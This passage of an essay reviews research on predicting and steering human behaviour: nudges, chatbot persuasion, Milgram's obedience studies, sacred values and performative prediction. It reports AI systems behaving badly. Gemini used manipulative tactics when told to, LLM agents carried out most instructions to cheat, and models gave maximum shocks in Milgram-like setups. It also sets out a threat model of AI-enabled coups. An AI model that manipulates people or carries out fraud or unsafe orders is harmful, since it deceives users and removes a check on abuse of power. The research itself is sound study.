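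These results depended on a fairly good imitation of people. When Dezfouli and colleagues instead trained a steering network on simulated Q-learners and tested it on their imitation of people, the target's share fell to 58%. A defender of the argument from unpredictability can fairly say that the steering relied on prediction here. But the pattern algorithm later got 69.8% without any such imitation, so in this task at least, detailed prediction was one way to steer people but not a requirement.

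The same method worked on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The steering network put more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people were more likely to make errors. The 139 people who faced its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the network could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how any participant was responding.

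The other task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner, which was a network. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the network's output determined how much was returned. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. This earned significantly more than random repayments would have.

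The researchers trained another version to equalize the two players' earnings and tested it on 155 people. If someone sent 10 units, for example, the partner received 30 and could return about 10, leaving each with about 20. The gap in earnings was smaller with this version than with the greedy one or with random repayments.

### Nudges outside the laboratory

Few people in such an experiment already prefer one button to another, but elsewhere they have habits and preferences. The best-studied way of steering people in those settings is the nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or their prices. One example is treating people as organ donors unless they opt out.

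In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled the published research on nudges and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had been nudged would score higher than one who hadn't about 62% of the time. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. If 40 teams test a useless nudge, one of them will probably get an impressive result by luck, and if only that team publishes, readers will think the nudge works.

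Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for publication bias and found an average effect of *d* = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. This lowers the 62% to about 51%. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11. They found strong evidence that giving people information has no effect on average. For changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default, the evidence was inconclusive, with an estimate of 0.12 and a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The effects also varied a lot, so some nudges may work even if the average one does not.

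Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects that such averages are meaningless with or without the correction, because they combine studies that have little in common. This is a good objection to quoting *d* = 0.04 as the power of nudging, since the average effect of a new default and a leaflet is a poor estimate of the effect of either.

Complete records from organisations that run nudges avoid much of the problem of failed trials going unreported. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who obtained the results of 126 trials by two nudge units, covering 23 million people. Those nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. For an agency that writes to a million people, a gain of 1.4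 points would mean 14,000 extra responses, which may well justify the cost of the mailing.

The pattern algorithm moved choices about 20 percentage points away from an even split. It controlled every reward available to participants over 100 consecutive choices, and they had no established preference for it to overcome. A letter from a government office is only one of many influences on its recipient. The laboratory figure is therefore a better guide to what a system could do if it controlled most of what people see and earn while they use it than to what a single message can do.

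### Chatbots that argue

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, which can answer people's objections. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In large experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended mainly on how much factual material it offered, and less on the size of the model or on tailoring the message to the person. Other experiments found that chatbots could be more persuasive than political consultants or people paid to persuade.

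Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written to fit a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues reached a different conclusion about tailoring, possibly because the two teams meant different things by personalisation. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right that tailoring adds little, a campaign needs to know very little about each voter, which counts against the argument that people are too unpredictable to steer. It also makes the influence look more like honest persuasion than control, unless the chatbot picks only the facts that favour one side.

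Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, ran experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy (such as police use of live facial recognition), a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, while it secretly argued for one side. With half of these people, the researchers instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. With the other half, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

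Participants then gave their view again and could back it with money. They could give up part of a bonus of about $3 for a campaign group or a trial of the supplement, or stake an extra $1 or so on their investment plan. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
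|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on the funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on the supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked money on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The percentages for changing sides cover only people who started on the opposite side, and they include anyone who crossed the midpoint, even from 49 to 51. Because the cards were also one-sided, the table shows how much a conversation adds to ordinary persuasion. It added a great deal on the funds, but on the supplements it helped only when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate people, perhaps because the cards, which took the form of customer reviews, were already effective. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health than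 on the other topics.

Gemini changed what people did with their money much less than it changed their opinions. The differences in donations and supplement trials are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in investment isn't, but people put the money into whatever plan they had chosen, so the difference may show that talking to Gemini made them more confident, not that they obeyed it.

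In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. About as many people changed sides in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on sources such as the news media were associated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have tried guilt most often on people who were already resisting.

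Results also differed by country. Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit money on health and policy, but less likely to become more convinced of a view they already held. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate to a campaign group. Akbulut and colleagues warn that results from one country may not hold in another. But they pooled the people who read cards with those who talked to Gemini, so these comparisons don't show whether the countries differed in how persuasive Gemini was or in how willing people were to spend a small bonus.

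### Awareness, time and moral stakes

None of the participants knew what the system they were using was meant to achieve. Someone who understood the pattern algorithm could have followed the pattern for most of the session, then switched sides to collect the rewards it had held back. Those who talked to Gemini about policies or funds mostly didn't notice a slant, and rated it about 3.5 out of 5 for giving a balanced and objective view. Those who talked to it about health, where it was least persuasive, rated it only about 2.5. Suspicion may have protected them, although a dull conversation could explain both the low rating and the weak persuasion.

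Each experiment was also brief, and the effects of steering may weaken or build up over months. The evidence on nudges is mixed. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run*, finds that environmental nudges still have effects up to 60 days later, though weaker ones. After correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, find no reliable effect to begin with. But a nudge usually happens once, while a chatbot or social media feed can keep adjusting to the same person for years.

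Nobody in these experiments had to do anything they thought wrong. Choosing a button or a fund didn't require moral approval. The policy questions were closer to matters of conscience, since many people have moral views on facial recognition or welfare. But Akbulut and colleagues always offered participants a petition and a campaign group that matched the view they held by the end. Gemini could succeed only by changing people's minds first, so it never had to get anyone to act against their own judgement.

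## How conscience holds up under pressure

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram pressured ordinary Americans to give another person what seemed to be electric shocks, which many of them found distressing. They had volunteered for what was advertised as a study of memory at Yale University. Each volunteer became a "teacher", who had to punish a "learner" for every mistake by pressing a switch marked with a higher voltage than the last, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set prompts, from a polite request to continue to a statement that the teacher had no choice.

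In the baseline version of Milgram's obedience experiment, the learner cried out from the next room, and 25 of 40 teachers still went on to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected about one person in 800 to do so. Their mistake slightly supports the argument from unpredictability, since even experts couldn't foresee what people would do. But it weakens the argument from conscience much more, because far fewer people refused than the psychiatrists expected.

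### The same order in different settings

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and most textbooks describe only a few. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to the last switch on the shock machine. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) obeyed, but the rate depended heavily on the setting.

| Version | Obeyed to 450 volts |
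|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the teacher read out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two other teachers urged the teacher to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The teacher held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
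| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The teacher chose the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, teachers who could choose the voltage almost never chose the highest shock, so few of them can have wanted to hurt anyone. In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner insisted on continuing, and all 20 teachers stopped.

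The groups were small. Two versions that differed only in the actors produced 26 and 20 obedient teachers out of 40, a gap that could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap between 37 and 4. Moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport made no reliable difference, nor did some other features that textbooks emphasise.

A forecaster who knew only which version each person faced, and guessed the more common outcome for that version, would have been right about 523 of the 740 people (71%), compared with 56% for predicting that everyone would refuse. This gain is modest and relies on hindsight. But an experimenter who could choose the version could raise obedience from 1 in 40 people to 37 in 40 without knowing anything about the individual participants.

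### Replications that stop at 150 volts

Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full procedure. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) therefore stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In the version Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 teachers had gone past that point, and 26 of those 33, or 79%, had continued to the end. In Burger's basic version, 70% of people were ready to go past it. If 79% of them would also have continued to the end, full obedience would have been about 55%, compared with Milgram's 65%. Burger had other participants first watch a supposed volunteer refuse, and 63% of them were still ready to go on, a much smaller effect than Milgram found with two rebels.

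Dariusz Doliński and colleagues tested 80 people in Poland with a similar short procedure and reported in 2017 that 90% pressed all ten switches. According to SPSP, a professional society of social psychologists, refusals were three times as common when the learner was a woman, but so few people refused that the difference may not be meaningful. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes another replication, in which the sex of the person giving the orders made no difference.

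In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) tried to make people feel more responsible for the learner. Half of the 80 participants taught the learner the material before testing him, while the others only tested him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to finish, compared with four of the other 40. That difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught him also needed more prompting, a statistically significant difference. Because the researchers had removed the learner's final demand to be released, these figures are a poor guide to how many people would continue after such a demand.

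### Who refused

In Milgram's experiments, most of the participants acting as teachers who ignored the learner's first demand to be let out never stopped. This suggests that the demand was an important moment, and that people who mean to refuse should do so early. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the one before, so someone who had accepted one had little new reason to reject the next.

In 2015 Laurent Bègue and colleagues found that people who scored higher on conscientiousness and agreeableness tended to give stronger shocks in a version of the experiment staged as a television game show. In personality tests, conscientiousness means being dutiful and organised, and a dutiful person may feel bound to finish the job. Grzyb and Dolinski also describe a study in which people whose heart rate varied more at rest, a sign that they cope better with stress, were less likely to obey.

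When Milgram later asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had refused put most of it on themselves. Those who had obeyed gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. Feeling responsible may have led people to refuse. But Milgram asked them afterward, and Grzyb and Dolinski point out that those who obeyed may have judged responsibility differently while they were pressing the switches.

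### Giving way or believing in the cause

Milgram thought that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people obeyed because they identified with science and believed the experiment was worthwhile. They point out that the experimenter's polite requests usually worked, but his one direct order, that the teacher had no choice, led people to refuse. *Shock Treatment* adds historical evidence from recent studies of officials like Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. These studies describe such officials as committed and inventive believers, although Eichmann has often served as the model of a bureaucrat who only followed orders.

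Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram, arguing that a polite request from a professor can feel like an order and that the fourth prompt contradicted an earlier promise that people could leave whenever they liked. Obedient teachers were also visibly tense, which is odd if they were pursuing a cause they believed in. When other researchers presented the experiment as a commercial marketing test instead of science, people obeyed just as often.

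Another explanation is that people dreaded a confrontation. When teachers could avoid giving the highest shocks without openly defying the experimenter, about 11% went to the end on average, compared with about 55% when stopping meant a clash. This explanation fits the low figure for the version in which the experimenter left the room, as well as Milgram's observation that teachers were afraid of seeming rude.

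The dispute matters because each explanation undermines a different premise of the argument from conscience. If people gave way while still thinking the shocks were wrong, then even an act this serious doesn't require moral assent, and premise 1 fails in this case. If they came to believe that science justified the shocks, then the experimenter produced their assent, and premise 2 fails. Some people probably did the first and others the second.

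A third group may have done neither, because they suspected that the shocks were fake. Haslam and colleagues note that some participants in Milgram's records found certain versions hard to take seriously, and that the experimenter often pressed people harder than the published script allowed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience and then presented the result as a conclusion about human nature. These are good reasons not to treat 62.5% as the share of people who would harm a stranger on request. They are weaker reasons to dismiss the differences between versions, unless people's suspicions differed in the same way.

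### When a machine gives the order

People might find an algorithm easier to defy than a person because it lacks visible signs of authority, such as a white coat. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb and Maj repeated Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot giving the orders to 20 people and a professor giving them to another 20. Two people in each group withdrew, according to Science in Poland. With groups this small, a real difference of 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

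A robot was less effective than a human at getting people to do a dull task. Konrad Maj and colleagues asked people to change the extensions of computer files, one after another, while a robot or a human supervised them. SWPS University reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. People supervised by the robot also took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 seconds for those supervised by the human. They may have feared a robot's disapproval less, which would fit the idea that people obey to avoid a confrontation.

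In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people would follow a rule without a supervisor. They showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Of the participants who believed that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who believed that another person had chosen it.

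People who felt closer to the rule-setter, whether human or machine, were more willing to follow the rule if they thought that others followed it or that others believed they should. A designer might therefore increase obedience by making a chatbot seem friendly, but Suri and colleagues did not test whether increasing closeness has that effect. Their experiment suggests that many people follow a machine's rule out of habit or respect for rules. Because the rule asked for nothing immoral, the experiment can't show whether they would also follow one that did.

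### Money and sacred values

Milgram's volunteers could keep their fee if they stopped, so his results reveal little about bribery. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied how people respond to offers of payment for a moral concession. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals.

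All the participants opposed the compromises in these deals. Some also ruled out any trade, however much it might benefit their people, which Ginges and colleagues call holding a sacred value. 46% of the settlers held this view on giving up land, as did 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four in five refugees on the right of return.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three kinds of deal. In one of the student surveys, the basic deal created two states but required Palestinians to give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A second group read that deal plus an Israeli payment of $1,000 a year to every Palestinian family for ten years. A third group read the basic deal plus a formal Israeli declaration giving up what Israel believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

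The money made the deal more acceptable to people who opposed the compromise but didn't consider the issue sacred. Among those who did, it increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. The settlers showed the same pattern. In their version of the deal, the United States would pay Israel $1 billion a year for a century.

In the bridge example, a company kept doubling its bribe to an official who would refuse any sum. The philosophical argument predicted only that larger offers would make no difference to her. Ginges and colleagues found that larger offers can increase resistance, so the official might report the company to the police instead of quietly refusing.

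The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among students with sacred values, it cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. If 20% would otherwise have reacted this way, halving the odds would bring the share down to about 11%. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters. It did this without making people more confident that the deal would succeed. *Reframing Sacred Values* uses surveys from the same conflict, interviews with its leaders and historical cases to suggest how negotiators could use reframing to get past such deadlocks.

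An optimiser with access to feedback could discover the same thing and offer an apology instead of cash. That may be honest persuasion. If Israel gave up a sacred claim of its own, the deal really would be fairer, and a Palestinian who then accepted it would not have been tricked. But the result shows that people who refuse any payment may still accept another kind of offer. However, the deals were hypothetical, and Ginges and colleagues measured feelings and support for violence, not behaviour. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students and invented cases, had suggested that people will compromise many of the values they call sacred if they are offered enough in return.

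### A fine that became a price

Payment can also weaken a moral motive. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and kept a teacher waiting. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

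In the following weeks, late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled. The most likely explanation is that parents had seen lateness as an imposition on the teacher and now saw it as a service they could buy. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had while it was in force. The small fine had removed their sense of obligation but gave them little financial reason to be on time. A much larger fine would probably have made them punctual.

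Keeping a teacher waiting is a minor wrong, so the result doesn't imply that a fee would make people comfortable with an unsafe bridge. Still, the parents and the Palestinian students both reacted to what the money seemed to mean. The students took it as an insult to a value they would not sell, while the parents began to see an obligation as an ordinary purchase. A controller who wants people to drop a scruple may therefore do better with a routine charge than with a bribe.

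### Predicting a moral judgement

The company could choose more easily between an apology, a bribe and a routine charge if it could predict how an official would judge the act. Language models predict average moral judgements very well. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 464 actions, and its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

In 2025, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models came close to the human verdicts when most people agreed, but did much worse as disagreement grew. Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to an international survey of values with those of people in dozens of countries. The match became weaker the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, with a correlation of −0.70. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps. Even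 so, a company that wants to know how one official will judge a hard case needs the kind of forecast that models have made least accurately.

To predict what an official will do, the company also has to know how firmly she will hold to her judgement when someone is standing over her. Most people who hear about Milgram's experiments say they would never behave like that, Tomasz Grzyb told SPSP. A perfect model of what people call wrong would have predicted that nearly everyone would refuse, the same mistake the psychiatrists made.

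### Agents that rarely refuse

The company can avoid that problem by giving the job to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied both the people who delegate and the agents who carry out their instructions. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers than they rolled.

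When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75% were. Among those who trained the machine by choosing a set of example reports, about half chose an honest set. Among those who set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. People using the dial could cheat without writing down a lie. Most of them probably had the same scruples as the people who reported honestly, but the dial made it easier not to think of the act as cheating.

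In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents doing a die task. About a quarter asked for some cheating, at about the same rate for human and machine agents. Across this task and a second one, in which people reported income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross, human agents carried out between 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Machine agents carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

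Those rates matter more when a fraud needs several agents. If three people must all comply, and each independently has a 40% chance of doing so, the fraud succeeds about 6% of the time. With machines that comply 95% of the time, it succeeds about 86% of the time. Copies of one model would probably tend to comply or refuse together, which would raise that figure further.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse to cheat. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity helped somewhat. The most effective method was to end each user's instructions with a sentence prohibiting misreporting the rolls. Even this usually failed to stop the cheating completely, and the prohibition has to be written separately for every task. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to deter.

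All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to the models on sale in late 2026, but later experiments have had similar results. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* reports on 11 models that anyone can download. Each model went through eight versions of the experiment 30 times, and most reached or approached the final shock before refusing. Some complied while expressing distress, much as Milgram's teachers did. In another study, described in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, researchers gave AI agents ranks and let them talk to one another. Agents in junior roles were easier to persuade and more likely to follow unsafe requests.

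Human agents are an imperfect safeguard, since they carried out a quarter or more of the dishonest instructions for a few cents. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose whether to delegate, only about half did, and 74% said afterwards that they would rather do such tasks themselves. Employers who hope to save money may be less reluctant to delegate.

### Rulers and the people who carry out their orders

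In 1741 the philosopher David Hume observed that the governed always outnumber those who govern them, so rulers depend on opinion, including the opinion of their own soldiers. A ruler who wants to arrest thousands of opponents needs soldiers, clerks and police officers to do it, and each of them can refuse, delay or warn someone. Scientific American's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?* notes that repressive governments often face organised resistance that includes their own senior officials.

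Refusal to obey has sometimes been decisive. When Wolfgang Kapp and his allies seized Berlin in 1920, senior civil servants would not work for them, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In Moscow in 1991, coup leaders ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, and the unit's officers refused. They acted partly from conscience, but they also had to consider what would happen to them if the coup failed.

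Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that machines could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, someone who controls those systems no longer needs thousands of people to cooperate. A soldier with a conscience as firm as Luther's could still refuse to take part, but the refusal would make no difference if the soldier wasn't needed. The argument doesn't depend on machines being better at persuading people or predicting what they will do.

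One reply is that engineers can build machines that refuse harmful orders. A machine doesn't fear its commander or get tired of saying no, and developers could make every copy refuse the same orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want developers to make AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. If this worked, machines could be a better safeguard than Milgram's teachers were.

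But identical copies also create a weakness. Suppose a ruler needs 60 of 100 army units to fire on a crowd, and each unit independently has a 40% chance of obeying. The chance that at least 60 obey is less than 1 in 10,000. If all 100 units run the same software, they all obey or all refuse, and the outcome depends on whoever wrote or last changed the software. Human units aren't fully independent either, because refusal can spread. In Milgram's experiment, two rebels cut obedience from 62.5% to 10%. A machine is unlikely to follow another machine's refusal unless someone has designed it to.

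Whether machine refusal protects anyone therefore depends on who controls the machine. A software company can add a prohibition that its customers can't remove, which could stop a customer who wants false certificates. It won't stop the company itself, or a government that can order the company to remove it. Customers may also look for a machine that won't refuse. When Köbis and colleagues let people choose agents by their past reports, people preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

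Getting someone or something else to do the act is the best supported of the three ways round a refusal, because it works even when nobody can change the refuser's conscience. Changing what the act seems to be has the next strongest support. The dial made cheating feel less like lying, and Milgram's teachers obeyed most often when somebody else pressed the switch. The evidence that controllers can change people's values is much weaker, since most of these experiments lasted an hour or less. The closest example is the parents in Haifa, who kept coming late after the fine was removed. Milgram's results also suggest another way round a refusal, which is not on the philosophers' list. Many teachers seem to have kept their moral judgement but gone on pressing the switches because refusing meant telling a man in a laboratory coat, to his face, that they would not continue.

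## Whether prediction and control make people more predictable

Experiments measure how predictable people are now, but several writers think people can become more or less predictable as the way they live changes. If so, prediction and control could gradually remove the unpredictability that might have limited them.

### A capacity that people could lose

The philosopher Hannah Arendt held that every birth brings a newcomer into the world who can begin something nobody expected. This capacity, which she called natality, makes human action unpredictable, but she thought people might lose it. *The Human Condition* (1958) warns that the trouble with behaviourism, the approach Skinner championed, is that it could become true. If a society treats people only as creatures that behave in regular ways, they may stop acting in any other way. Arendt adds that "human material" is not a harmless metaphor,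 because treating people as material to be shaped destroys what makes them human even if it leaves them alive.

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, describes a commercial motive for shaping people. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that companies collect data about people's lives and sell predictions based on it. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A*, she says that companies eventually found that the most predictive data come from intervening in what people do. She gives the example of the mobile game *Pokémon Go*, which herded players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

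Zuboff wants to protect what she calls the right to the future tense, which is people's ability to imagine a future, commit themselves to it and bring it about. Her example, in an excerpt that Neil published as *"The right to the future tense" by Shoshana Zuboff*, is her promise to finish her book. She explains why this ability needs to be a right by borrowing the philosopher John Searle's argument that people turn a basic ability into a formal right only when something threatens it, which is why nobody has declared a right to breathe.

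A promise makes the person who gives it easier to predict. Zuboff accepts this and quotes Arendt's description of promises as "islands of predictability" in an ocean of uncertainty. Both therefore object to predictability that other people impose, not to the kind that people create by keeping their word. A pharmacist who has refused for thirty years to sell opioids without a prescription is predictable, but has lost nothing that Zuboff and Arendt want to protect.

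Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that privacy law should protect what no calculation can settle about a person. She means that a person's data can be processed in several ways to produce different identities, not that people have a small hidden core computers can't reach. The same bank statements might describe a generous friend or a bad credit risk. In her view, people exercise their agency by finding their way among these identities. A system can narrow that choice even when its conclusions are false, because institutions that believe them change the person's surroundings. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, similarly argues that nobody can predict complex behaviour precisely, but that people at the margins of society are harmed most when such systems fail.

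In *Prophecy* (2026), Carissa Véliz writes that "predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). The bookseller Popular lists among the book's insights that predictions about humans tend to fulfil themselves. The Philosopher's reviewer, Martin Cohen, objects to Véliz's advice to live in the present and ignore the prophets, because charities and conservationists need to think about possible futures and have the power to change them. This is a good objection to her remedy, but it doesn't address her claim that predictions change what happens.

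All four writers combine a claim about what happens with a claim about what people ought to protect.

| Writer | What happens | What people ought to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Arendt | People may stop acting unexpectedly if society treats them as creatures that only behave | The capacity to begin something new |
| Zuboff | Companies that sell predictions profit from shaping behaviour | The right to commit oneself to a future of one's own |
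| Hildebrandt | Institutions that act on inferences, true or false, narrow who a person can be | The freedom to be more than one calculation's result |
| Véliz | Predictions about people tend to fulfil themselves | People's control over their own lives, and the uncertainty that democracy needs |

Evidence can test only the claims about what happens. Someone who doubts all of those claims could still think the capacities are worth protecting, much as people value free speech in countries where nobody threatens it.

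### A model that changes its own test

Véliz's claim that predictions fulfil themselves has a mathematical counterpart. Programmers usually test a forecasting model on data that would be the same whatever the model said. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop that assumption. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results when somebody acts on the model's forecasts. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to produce:

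PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data this one produces. Retraining a stable model on the latest data therefore leaves it unchanged.

An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. Suppose half of an employer's staff have long commutes and half have short ones. Without any intervention, 64% of the long commuters and 36% of the short commuters would leave within three years. But the employer moves training away from people it expects to leave. For every 10 percentage points that a group's forecast is above 50%, 3 more people in 100 leave, and for every 10 points below, 3 fewer leave.

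The first model learns from old records and forecasts that 64% of the long commuters will leave. The employer cuts their training, and 68.2% leave (64 + 0.3 × 14). A model retrained on that result forecasts 68.2%, and 69.5% leave. The forecasts level off at 70%, because 64 + 0.3 × 20 = 70. The short commuters' figures move the same amount in the opposite direction and level off at 30%. If leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, the average squared error in either group is as follows.

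| Situation | Forecast for long commuters | Long commuters who leave | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts on the forecast | 64% | 64% | 0.230 |
| The employer acts on the first model | 64% | 68.2% | 0.219 |
| Stable model | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal model | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |

The stable model's forecasts look perfect, although the model itself causes 6 of the 70 points. Half of the whole staff leave in every row, so the employer keeps no more people than before, and the only change is that it is easier to tell who will leave.

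The optimal model is more troubling. It forecasts 85% when only 74.5% leave, yet it has the lowest error because the exaggeration pushes the two groups further apart, which makes each easier to predict. An optimiser searching for the lowest error would select it even if nobody wanted anyone to leave. But ordinary retraining would stop at 70%, and Perdomo and colleagues find that minimising performative risk directly is generally harder than reaching a stable model.

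A forecast can also fulfil itself and leave people harder to predict. Suppose 20% of staff would have left, but their employer neglects them because it expects them to leave, and this raises the figure to 40%. The entropy of each person's decision then rises from 0.72 bits to 0.97. Véliz may therefore be right that predictions tend to fulfil themselves, but it does not follow that people become more predictable.

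Retraining does not always settle on a stable model, either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is well behaved and people respond mildly enough to changes in the model. In their example of a stronger response, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a broad class of learning algorithms will still settle on a stable mixture of models, however people respond. Against someone who always does the opposite of the forecast, such an algorithm could hover just above and below one half. That would be stable because no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better, but it would predict the person's choices no better than a coin toss.

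Economists changed a market in this way with the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for what a financial option should cost. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who found that traders' prices moved closer to the model's results after they adopted it. Prices moved away again after the stock market crash of 1987, so people who start to behave as a model predicts may not keep doing so.

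A model's record of accurate forecasts can't show how much of that accuracy the model itself caused. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes and still make forecasts that no practical test can distinguish from what really happened. Eurasia Review proposes that institutions also record what they did in response to each forecast. The employer could go further by hiding some employees' forecasts from their managers, then comparing the rate at which those employees leave with the rate for everyone else.

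### Feeds and the people who use them

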